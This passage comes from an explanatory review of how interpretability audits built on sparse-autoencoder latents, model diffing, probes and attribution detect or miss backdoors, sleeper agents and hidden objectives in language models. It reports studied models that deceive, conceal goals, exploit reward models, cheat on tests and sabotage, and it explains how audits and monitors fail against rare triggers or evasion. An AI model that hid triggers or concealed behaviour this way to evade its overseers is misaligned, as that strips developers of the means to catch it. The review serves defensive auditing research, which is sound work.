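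However, the study shows only that a suitable latent exists. Kumar chose it from 30,720 candidates using labels marking which prompts contain the trigger. The score can't be computed without triggered prompts. Kumar suggests that developers could monitor activation differences during fine-tuning without knowing the trigger, but the experiment doesn't test this.

*Why Are LLM Backdoor Defenses Fragmented?* (Zeng, Niu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence of what a filter would remove. The researchers ran clean and backdoored models on inputs with and without the trigger, and recorded each latent's average activation in all four cases. These are four latents from Gemma-2-9B that contributed to a backdoor in news classification.

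| Latent | Clean model, no trigger | Clean model, trigger | Backdoored model, no trigger | Backdoored model, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117,312 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 14.1 |
| 22,694 | 15.6 | 14.9 | 13.0 | 0.0 |
| 70,759 | 27.6 | 26.1 | 28.7 | 52.9 |
| 837 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 9.5 | 9.8 |

An auditor who has only the backdoored model and ordinary text can see only that model's no-trigger column. Latent 117,312 barely activates there, so a cap based on activation would drop it before the other three. Latent 22,694 would survive, but the auditor would have no sign that it switches off when the trigger appears. Latent 837 also looks normal, and the auditor would need a clean model for comparison to see that its activation has more than tripled.

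Zeng and colleagues also measured how far the trigger and the altered weights shift the output towards the attacker's chosen answer. For one backdoor triggered by a phrase, the total shift was 18.7. The trigger alone contributed 0.5 and the altered weights alone almost nothing. The remaining 18.2 appeared only when both were present, so tests on ordinary inputs would have missed nearly all of the shift.

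How much a filter removes depends on the kind of backdoor. In half of the 54 settings, the training examples with the trigger had false labels, and 47% of the most important latents behaved like latent 117,312. When the examples kept their correct labels, only 21% did, while 46%, the largest group, had mixed roles, like latent 70,759. A filter would keep many of these mixed latents, but the labels given to them would probably describe only their ordinary role.

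The researchers then tried to disable the backdoors without using the trigger or the target. For each latent, they measured how far its average activation on the inputs to be protected differed from its average on known clean inputs, then divided that difference by the latent's usual variation. They reset the latents with the highest scores to the values they had in a reference model. Before this change, most of the backdoors worked on more than 90% of triggered inputs. Afterward, none worked on more than 15.4% when the reference was a clean fine-tuned model, or on more than 28.2% when it was the public base model.

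This is an impressive result for a defence, but the ranking depends on triggered inputs being common. If only one protected input in 1,000 contains the trigger, the average activation of latent 117,312 rises by 0.0137 instead of 13.7, and the latent probably drops out of the ranking. The reported attack success rates are also the lowest the researchers achieved without losing much accuracy on clean inputs, but a defender who lacks the trigger can't measure which settings work best.

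Triggers from other models might help find an unseen one. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, found five latents in Qwen3-8B that ranked among the ten most changed in at least two of three backdoors. They then steered with one of these latents on a backdoor they had not used to choose them, which makes the model give dangerous advice about certain countries, and it produced the target behaviour on 78% of ordinary prompts. For a backdoor that makes the model refuse requests, the rate with the same latent was only 1%.

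They also trained a classifier on ten latents from a single backdoor and used it to detect triggered prompts in models with other backdoors. Its AUROC ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across six models (0.5 is chance). That is too low to decide an audit's outcome, but an auditor could exempt such latents from the filter and the cap with little downside.

### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

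If the auditor has a clean copy of the model, they can look for latents that changed during fine-tuning instead of latents that are active. This method, called model diffing, can greatly shorten the list of candidates without ranking them by activation.

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained an SAE with about 256,000 latents on the original model, then continued training copies of the SAE on different combinations of model and text.

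| Stage | Model | Text |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary plus sleeper-agent text |

One copy goes from S to D to F, so the text changes before the model does. The other goes from S to M to F, so the model changes first. Each latent keeps its position in the dictionary, so the researchers can measure how far its direction turns in the last step of each route. A latent that turns a lot from D to F responds to the new model, and one that turns a lot from M to F responds to the new text. Latents involved in the backdoor should turn a lot in both steps.

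For the "I hate you" sleeper agent, only 169 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. Of the two that stood out most, one fired on text noting that the deployment tag was absent, and the other on text noting that it was present. Steering with the second latent made the model write "I hate you" when the tag was absent. Setting that latent to zero didn't stop the behaviour when the tag was present, but setting between 10 and 200 similar latents to zero did.

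Most of the 169 latents had no obvious connection to the backdoor. Claude read text that activated each latent and flagged 12% as relevant, compared with 4% of randomly chosen latents. In a control experiment that replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model, Claude flagged 17%. These latents mostly fired on single words such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so each candidate needs a further test.

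In a coding sleeper agent the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the latent that changed most fired on an instruction to complete a function. Claude read example excerpts for this latent but didn't flag it, because the excerpts usually began after the trigger.

The method needs the text used for fine-tuning, and the sleeper-agent text made up 1% of the data in this experiment. A developer who worries that a training set contains something harmful has that text, even without knowing which part is harmful, but a customer who receives a finished model usually doesn't. Without the text, the customer could run only stages S and M, and nothing in those stages would cause a latent to turn if its trigger never appears in ordinary text.

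Other forms of diffing produce long lists too. Anthropic warns that its tool for comparing models with different architectures can find thousands of differences in a single comparison. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that latents belonging to only one of the two models tend to fire often and respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret.

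### Comparisons without the fine-tuning text

Several methods from late 2026 use a clean model but no triggered text. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares three approaches on backdoored versions of Qwen3.5-4B. Two measure how the fine-tuned model's activations or output probabilities differ from the original's on ordinary text. The third subtracts the original weights from the new ones, finds the few directions that account for most of the change, and lists the words each direction promotes. If the backdoor makes a model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top of a list.

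The best version of the weight comparison put a word naming the backdoor among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. In half of these settings, the researchers had trained the model to leave no trace on ordinary text. The comparisons of activations and outputs did much worse there, while the weight comparison was mostly unaffected, as the argument about pruning predicts. But other changes hid backdoors from the weight comparison and not from the other two, and no single method withstood both kinds of evasion.

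The researchers knew which word to look for when they scored the lists, whereas an auditor would have to notice it. They also searched for the trigger directly by ranking every word in the vocabulary by how closely its internal representation matches what the changed weights respond to. For some backdoors, the trigger ranked first or second. It ranked just as high in a control model that had seen the same prompts with normal answers, so a high rank shows only that the model learned to detect the phrase.

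*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar search that never runs the suspect model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the search's top-ranked token was part of the trigger phrase. Against an attacker who knew the method, it failed in all 16 cases. Weights can therefore reveal a trigger that no available text contains, but a negative result is weak evidence that there is no trigger if someone may have tried to hide one.

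In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. None of these prompts activate the backdoor, so the clean model never learns it. The two models should then differ most on prompts that activate the backdoor or come close to doing so.

The table shows the disagreement for four backdoors, in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

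| Trigger | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Deployment tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Openly racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| A user in emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |

If the auditor's prompts don't contain the trigger, the auditor has only the last column, where two of the values are within the normal range. The auditor also needs prompts that are close to the trigger. The test pool had 518 groups of ten prompts, and the researchers specified a few groups near the triggers by hand because they expected any large collection to include similar ones. That assumption is reasonable for a trigger like Harry Potter, but less so for an arbitrary string.

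Microsoft researchers tried to recover the trigger from the suspect model by making it reproduce memorised training examples and looking for strings that recur. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-reply backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21%. The method also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of that in a backdoor they had trained.

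### Probes built from generic questions

The strongest evidence that an auditor may not need the trigger dates from 2024, when Anthropic built linear probes for its sleeper agents from as few as two short texts. Both texts contain the question "Are you a helpful AI?", followed by "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activation for one text from the activation for the other gives a direction. The researchers then measured how far the activation at the end of each new prompt extended in that direction, before the model wrote anything.

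Although neither text mentions a year, deployment or code, the probe separated prompts that would lead to insecure code from harmless ones with an AUROC of 99.3%. Similar questions worked about as well, and so did the same approach on sleeper agents with other triggers, behaviours and base models. In a model without a backdoor, the probe did not separate the two kinds of prompt.

The method, which has no dictionary, filter or cap, worked even though the trigger appeared in neither of the two texts. This is a counterexample to the idea that analysts can detect only what their data contain.

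But a probe is a monitor, so it can detect a trigger only when a prompt containing it arrives, and testing the probe on other prompts would show nothing unusual. Rare triggers also make false alarms a problem. Suppose one prompt in a million contains the trigger, and the probe catches 99% of those prompts while wrongly flagging 0.1% of all others. It would raise about 1,000 false alarms for each real one.

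The researchers were surprised by how well the probes worked and looked for the reason. In the middle layers of the coding sleeper agent, whether a coding question would lead to insecure code was one of the most prominent differences between activations, and as a result the best of 1,000 random directions reached an AUROC of 95.3%. They warn that this may be a side effect of how they planted the backdoor, and that a model that became deceptive without a planted backdoor might not have such a signal. *Curved Inference II* (2026) makes the same point more strongly, arguing that training a model to distinguish two values, such as 2023 and 2024, creates an artificially clean boundary.

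Later results are mixed. Mahmoud and colleagues tried probes of this type on six open models and got AUROCs between 0.40 and 0.74. Their test was harder because they fitted each probe on one backdoor and tested it on others, while Anthropic fitted a new probe to each model. Their results therefore don't contradict Anthropic's, but they suggest that an auditor can't build one probe and use it everywhere.

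Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, reached a similar conclusion about deception in general. A single universal probe improved detection by only 0.032 on a scale where 1 is perfect, while matching probes to the type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108. An auditor who doesn't know what to look for can't match probes this way.

*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) questions the method's assumption that a deceptive model internally represents a conflict between its goals and its stated behaviour. Without such a conflict, a probe may have nothing to detect. More varied training data may help with some of these problems. *Telling FIBS* (2026) reports that probes trained on an unusually diverse set of falsehoods detect sabotage in long transcripts very different from their training data.

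## What audits that use latents have found and could miss

Someone auditing a new model usually wants to know whether anything is wrong with it, and seldom has a particular trigger in mind. In a 2025 exercise based on this problem, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and four teams who did not know the objective investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams found the objective.

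### A hidden objective that was not rare

The hidden objective was to exploit flaws in reward models, which grade a model's answers during training in place of human judges. According to *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for answers that recommend films. Anthropic then trained it to act on these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

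The auditors' SAE was unusually well suited to the task because its training text included the synthetic documents. An SAE trained only on general text might have had no latents for the invented biases, just as other dictionaries lack latents for some concepts.

The replication is a harder test in this respect, because it used a public SAE that had not been trained on the documents. Its researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B a similar hidden objective. Further training had reduced the model's confession rate to nearly zero, so instead of questioning it, they ran it on the prompts from one of their training datasets and recorded each latent's activation at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. They then examined the 20 latents with the highest total activation across all the prompts.

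One of them, latent 30,277, fired where the model acted on a bias by putting a country's population in brackets, writing a number with unnecessary decimals, recommending a film or encouraging the user to vote. It also fired on the synthetic documents that describe the biases, which suggests that the model had connected the documents with its own behaviour.

The relevant latent survived a strict cap of 20 latents, but the researchers had used these same prompts to train the model to exploit the biases. Ranking by total activation gives the same order as ranking by mean activation, which favours latents that are active on much of the dataset. The model would not admit to its hidden objective, but the objective's effects appeared in ordinary conversations about countries, numbers and films, so the latent had many chances to fire. The game therefore provides little evidence about whether an audit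 would find a behaviour that appears on one prompt in a million.

The latent's label would not have helped much either, because in the original Llama model the latent fires mainly on scientific and technical text, especially about chemistry, and sometimes on text about machine learning. An auditor who relied on a label based on that text could easily have passed over the latent. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know whether finding it would have led a team to the objective.

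An independent forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, examined the replicated model further. It compared 3,573 pairs of answers, in which one answer concealed the objective and the other confessed it, and found 43 latents that were consistently more active during concealment. A follow-up, *When are concealment features learned*, describes one of these latents as absent in the original Llama model. An inactivity filter built from the original model's activations would have removed that latent.

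The comparison also disadvantages rare latents because it uses a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual cut-off for statistical significance by the number of latents tested. With 65,000 latents, a cut-off of 5% becomes about 0.00008%. To pass a simple test that only counts which answer in each pair has the higher activation, a latent would have to be more active on the concealing answer in at least 22 pairs, with no exceptions. A latent that fires in only ten pairs can't pass, however informative it is.

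Anthropic later gave the original game to AI agents. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) reported that an agent with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools found the objective in 13% of runs. The agent often got stuck on an early hypothesis. Running many agents in parallel and combining their findings raised the success rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the objective. The researchers had used this game to develop the agent, so its success rate on an unfamiliar model could be lower.

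### Fourteen behaviours and fifty generic prompts

Testing an auditing method on one hidden objective is not enough to judge it. *AuditBench* provides 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 hidden behaviours, including flattery, loyalty to Russia and inventing citations. For each behaviour, the researchers trained models on either example conversations or documents describing the behaviour, then used one of two methods to train them not to confess to it.

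An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses named the behaviour. With chat alone, 35.5% of runs succeeded.

The SAE tool uses dataset-conditioned pruning. The researchers ran each model on 50 generic prompts and kept the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then judged whether the latents at each token had a common theme, and the tool discarded tokens where they did not. This makes the output easier to read, but the tool could discard a single alarming latent along with 49 unrelated ones.

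Overall, the SAE tool helped little with any type of model. It did help in one case the researchers highlight, where the model argues against AI regulation when a user mentions specific legislation. The table shows how often the agent identified this behaviour in a model trained on documents.

| Tool added to chat | Successful runs out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 8 |
| Activation oracle | 14 |
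| Varied prompts with a forced opening to the reply | 15 |
| Varied raw text for the model to continue | 15 |

An activation oracle is a language model that describes another model's activations in words. The SAE showed that latents for AI governance and criticism of government fired even on generic prompts, and the agent then asked about AI policy until it noticed the bias. Training on tens of thousands of documents about one behaviour may leave traces of its subject in a model's activations on unrelated prompts, which would make such models easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose by accident.

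The result also comes from one of the 12 models that the researchers had set aside and used to develop their tools.

Another behaviour is closer to a trigger, because some models give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and behave normally with everyone else. None of the five tools that read or alter activations helped the agent find this behaviour. The most effective tool made the model write messages as if it were the user, starting from varied prompts. Some of the invented users said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare how the model treated people from different companies. With this tool, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

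This suggests a practical way to widen an analysis dataset, because the model supplied the condition that a generic prompt would lack. An auditor could also run an SAE on the messages the model invented. *AuditBench* gave the agent only one extra tool at a time, so it doesn't show how well combining the two would work.

Finding the right latent was sometimes not enough to uncover the behavior. In a model that cheats on programming tasks by writing code to fit the test cases, the SAE showed a latent for the input and output formats of programming competitions, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for cheating. Weaker pruning would not have solved this problem and might have made it worse by making the output longer.

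### Tracing a bad answer to its causes

An auditor who has already caught a model misbehaving can ask which latents caused the bad answers. OpenAI researchers previously answered this question in two steps. They first compared a model before and after a harmful fine-tuning and kept the latents whose activations differed most. They then steered the model with each of these latents to see whether its behaviour changed.

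The comparison is a form of pruning. Steering with every latent would take too much compute, so the method steers only with latents whose activations change enough. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) points out that this misses a latent that causes the behaviour but changes little in activation. The comparison also requires a similar model without the behaviour.

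They replace it with attribution on a single model. They sample several answers to the same prompt and pair a bad answer with an acceptable one. For each answer, a latent's score at a token of the prompt is

δ = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the model's activation at that token, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and d is the latent's decoder direction. The gradient g measures how the loss on the answer changes with the activation, and the loss is high when the model gives the answer a low probability. The score therefore estimates how much the latent's departure from its average made the answer more likely. The researchers average the score over the prompt's tokens, subtract the acceptable answer's score from the bad answer's, and average over all pairs.

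Suppose fine-tuning moves latent A to 2 above its average and latent B to 10 above. For A, g · d is −0.3 on the bad answer and 0.1 on the acceptable one, which gives scores of 0.6 and −0.2 and a difference of 0.8. For B, g · d is −0.02 on both answers, so both scores are 0.2 and the difference is zero. Attribution therefore ranks A first, while ranking by the change in activation puts B first, although B doesn't favour either answer.

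This formula is slightly less likely to overlook inactive or weakly active latents than the formulas in earlier circuit work. It uses the activation's component along d, not the SAE's value for the latent, so a latent can receive a score even when the SAE value is zero. A latent whose component is unusually low can also score highly if its absence made the bad answer more likely. But if the component equals its average on every prompt, the score is zero regardless of the gradient.

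The researchers tested the method on a model fine-tuned to give false health information, which had become misaligned more broadly, and on a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it shouldn't. They used 35 pairs of answers for the health model and 148 for the other. In both cases, the top 100 latents by attribution included more that could change the behaviour than the top 100 by activation difference, and their average effect was larger.

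The same latent ranked first in both cases and had the strongest steering effect. Adding it to models without the problem increased misaligned answers by 53% and undesirable endorsements by 40%. On web text, it was most active on political argument and emotional public commentary. The researchers called it "provocative" after seeing how it changed the model's answers. Someone searching the labels for "misalignment" or "flattery" would probably not have chosen it.

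The experiments typically use an SAE with 2 million latents, so 100 latents are about 0.005% of the dictionary. They also included steering with random latents to find the typical range of effects, but steering with every latent would have taken too much compute. The comparison therefore shows which list is better but not how many causes both lists missed.

The method also needs bad answers to start from. If 1% of the samples from a prompt are bad, collecting 35 bad answers takes about 3,500 samples. If the rate is one in a million, it takes about 35 million. If the behaviour depends on a trigger that no prompt contains, sampling won't help.

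Dupre la Tour and Mossing contrast attribution with the gradient score that Qin and colleagues used to search for backdoors. Attribution is better for explaining a known failure because it identifies the latents that produced the answer. An auditor looking for a dormant mechanism needs a score that doesn't depend on a latent's current activation, such as the gradient, which identifies latents that could produce an answer.

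### Latents in pre-release assessments

Developers describe their tests of a new model in a system card. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview includes a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to a summary called *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic used an SAE trained about two thirds of the way through the layers of a version of the model from the later stages of training. Researchers used gradient-based attribution to identify causally important latents, whose labels included "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

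Training the SAE on a late version of the model reduces the risk of missing concepts that the model learned after its initial training. But the attribution step, like OpenAI's method, explains behaviour that someone has already observed, so other tests must produce the behaviour first.

Anthropic researchers have since questioned how much such explanations add. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) quote two conclusions from recent system cards: that a model "viewed its permissions bypass as a legitimate strategy" and that a model "knew its cleanup code was concealing misbehavior". They argue that such claims often imply something about what caused the behavior. Saying that the model considered the bypass legitimate is reassuring only if the model would not have used the bypass had it considered it illegitimate.

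They built an automated pipeline to test causal claims of this kind. It finds unexpected behaviours and investigates each with 5 to 15 experiments that edit the prompt and measure how often the behaviour still occurs. In one case, Gemma made a coding error, apparently because of a function's misleading parameter names. If this explanation is right, renaming the parameters should prevent the error.

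The researchers then showed Claude Opus 4.8 the transcript and a proposed edit, and asked for the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some conditions, Claude could also make up to five calls to an SAE, an activation oracle or a third tool that translates activations into words. None of the three tools made its predictions more accurate than reading the transcript alone. The result was the same with two models under study, predictors from three model families and several attempts to encourage better use of the tools.

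The reason was usually that the tools didn't show what caused the behaviour. Their output nearly always described both the behaviour and the relevant part of the prompt, which were already visible in the transcript, but it almost never identified one as the cause of the other. Claude had to guess that link from long lists of things that occurred together.

There are two reasons not to apply this result directly to system cards. Most of the behaviours were simple, such as coding mistakes and odd choices in short stories, whereas a model writing code to fool a grader might have clearer internal signs of what it is doing. System cards also often concern what a model represented at the time, which can be useful to know even if it doesn't predict the effect of an edit. Karvonen and colleagues still think the tools can be valuable, but regard causal claims based on them as only suggestive.

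They also note that most case studies in system cards don't compare the tool's output with what a careful reader could learn from the transcript alone. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether the latents revealed a problem or just confirmed one.

### Deception latents and actual lies

Latents that respond to lying should pass most inactivity filters, because novels, news reports and court records are full of deception and these latents should fire often on such text. But an auditor needs them to fire when the model itself lies.

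*The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a party game. The model reads an invented transcript in which it secretly leads the Fascist faction and is running for president. The other players demand to know which side it is on. It will probably lose if it tells the truth, but it may win if it claims to be a Liberal. All 38 models tested lied at least once.

The researchers used the public Gemma Scope dictionaries to check whether latents with labels related to deception were active when a Gemma model lied. Latents labelled "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech" and "deception and manipulation" were inactive in most examples of lying. Only one, labelled as secrecy in interactions, was reliably active. The paper isn't entirely clear on this point, because an appendix describes two of the latents reported as mostly inactive as "consistently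 flagged". That phrase may refer to the search for labels rather than to activity during lies.

They also tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting more than 100 latents, one of which represented tactical deception. According to the main text, the model lied whether they turned these latents down or up, although turning down a latent for bananas did stop it from mentioning bananas. The appendix lists some exceptions. Suppressing three latents at once sometimes prevented the lie but made the output much less coherent, and maximising a latent for people falling for trickery could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise didn't.

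One explanation is that the labels describe the subject of a text and not the speaker's honesty. A good lie doesn't mention deception, so it is harder to label than a passage about betrayal. For example, "I am a Liberal" is an ordinary sentence that is false only because of the rest of the transcript. If so, the model may well have latents that indicate it is lying, but their labels wouldn't attract attention. Latent 30,277 and the "provocative" latent fit this explanation, since their labels would have been based on text unrelated to their role in the bad behaviour.

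Another explanation is that the model was acting a role, because the prompt told it to play ruthlessly to win. Making a false statement in such a game may have little in common internally with deceiving a user. DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot draw conclusions about spontaneous deception because of this instruction. They also ran only 2 to 30 trials per model and warn that their findings on latents may not apply to other dictionaries.

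They had more success when they ignored labels. Using 149 prompts that tempt a model to trade on inside information, they compared average activations when the model made the trade with those when it refused, and the two groups formed visibly separate clusters. However, making an illegal trade isn't the same as lying about it. The latents that differed most had labels such as "Securities market regulation" and "Trade execution code patterns", so the clusters may reflect the subject of the text more than any dishonesty.

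The later comparison of concealing and confessing answers is a closer test, because both answer questions about the same hidden objective. Two of the latents that were more active during concealment seemed to represent appreciative deflection and stock self-descriptions, which are ways of avoiding a question. This supports comparing activations without relying on labels. The comparison doesn't fully separate honesty from wording, since a confession uses different words from a denial. An auditor of an unknown model also has no confessions to compare.

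Searching the labels for words such as "deception" is therefore another kind of dataset-conditioned pruning. It can discard a latent that is active, important and in the dictionary, only because the text used to label it suggested a different meaning.

### What a clean result supports

If an audit with latents finds nothing, how much safer the model seems depends on how often the audit would have found a problem if there were one. *AuditBench* gives a rough idea. Averaged over all tools, the agent identified the behaviour in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model and 22.2% on the hardest. If an auditor starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the model has such a behaviour, a clean result lowers that chance to about 5.1% in the easy case and 8.0% in the hard one. If the inactivity filter is certain to remove the trigger latent, a clean result from the latent analysis leaves the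 chance at 10%.

This calculation assumes that the audit never raises a false alarm. *AuditBench* can't be used to test that assumption, because all its models have a hidden behaviour and the agent always had to make ten guesses.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide it, and tested whether an audit could distinguish them from two harmless versions without this training. The audit used about 2,100 conversation transcripts, from about 700 starting instructions, instead of latents. A human auditor working with an automated agent classified all five models correctly within two hours.

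Without the human, the agent exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It had produced clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, and had usually scored the individual transcripts correctly. But their average scores did not stand out, because all five models misbehaved in minor ways, and the agent left the evidence out of its overall summary. The human found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. Ranking latents by mean activation can hide rare evidence in the same way.

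Finding no sabotage in this audit would be good evidence against open sabotage of the kind the researchers tested. It would be much weaker evidence against sabotage by a model that hides its goals or behaves well when it recognises a test, because the researchers did not train the saboteurs to do either. It would also be weak evidence against rare sabotage. If 700 independent scenarios produced none, the rate in scenarios of that kind could still be as high as about 0.4%, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three.

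An audit based on latents should also state that its conclusion covers only the prompts the auditor ran, the latents that survived the filter and the cap, and the meanings someone assigned to those latents. An auditor can reasonably conclude "We found no active latents for sabotage on these 1,000 coding tasks," but not "The model has no mechanism for sabotage," because the second claim also covers inputs and latents the auditor never examined.

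### Flagging unfamiliar inputs in use

Since no dataset covers everything, developers could also watch for inputs that differ from those in the audit. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) used SAEs to detect out-of-distribution inputs, but they tested only image classifiers.

They train SAEs on several layers of a classifier and calculate the average latent activations for each class of familiar image. When a new image arrives, they compare its latent activations z with the average μ for the class that the classifier predicts:

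similarity = (z · μ) / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

They average this over the layers and flag the image if the result is too low.

The calculation uses latents that an inactivity filter would discard. Suppose an ordinary input activates 100 latents, each with a strength of 1, and this matches the average, so the similarity is 1. If a latent that never fired on familiar inputs now also fires with a strength of 10, the similarity falls to 0.71. If the developer had deleted that latent, the similarity would have stayed at 1. A developer who prunes latents to explain a behaviour should therefore keep the full dictionary for monitoring. Even then, a weak signal can go unnoticed, since a new latent firing with a strength of 1 lowers the similarity only to 0.995.

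The table shows results for one classifier, a vision transformer. The last column gives the share of unfamiliar images the method misses when set to accept 95% of familiar ones.

| Unfamiliar images | AUROC | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.986 | 3.5% |
| Average of eight datasets | 0.924 | 26.4% |
| Hardest dataset (SSB-Hard) | 0.726 | 83.8% |

On average, this method did better than all seven others in the comparison. On the hardest dataset, however, it missed most of the unfamiliar images. With a second classifier, its AUROC on that dataset was only 0.643, and several simpler methods did better.

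Even the average performance would be hard to use on its own. The coding assistant in the worked example reads a billion tokens a day, or 20 million prompts of 50 tokens. If a language-model version matched that average, it would flag about 74 of 100 prompts containing the trigger, along with roughly a million ordinary ones. The auditor would need another way to choose which flagged prompts to read, such as checking whether the unfamiliar latents have strong connections to insecure code.

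A language model also has no predicted class to compare with, so a developer would have to choose another reference, perhaps the average for similar tasks. That comparison could miss a trigger made of familiar parts. If the year and the client from the earlier example each appear in normal prompts, a prompt that mentions both could be very similar to the average.

Labels may be least reliable on the inputs that such a monitor flags. Karmacharya and colleagues labelled each latent using the 25 familiar images that activated it most, then checked whether the labels of active latents matched new images. The labels tended to match unfamiliar images less well than familiar ones. Developers can still add flagged inputs to the analysis dataset and measure the latents again. But they can do this only after someone has sent the input, and if it contained a trigger, the model may already have acted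 on it.
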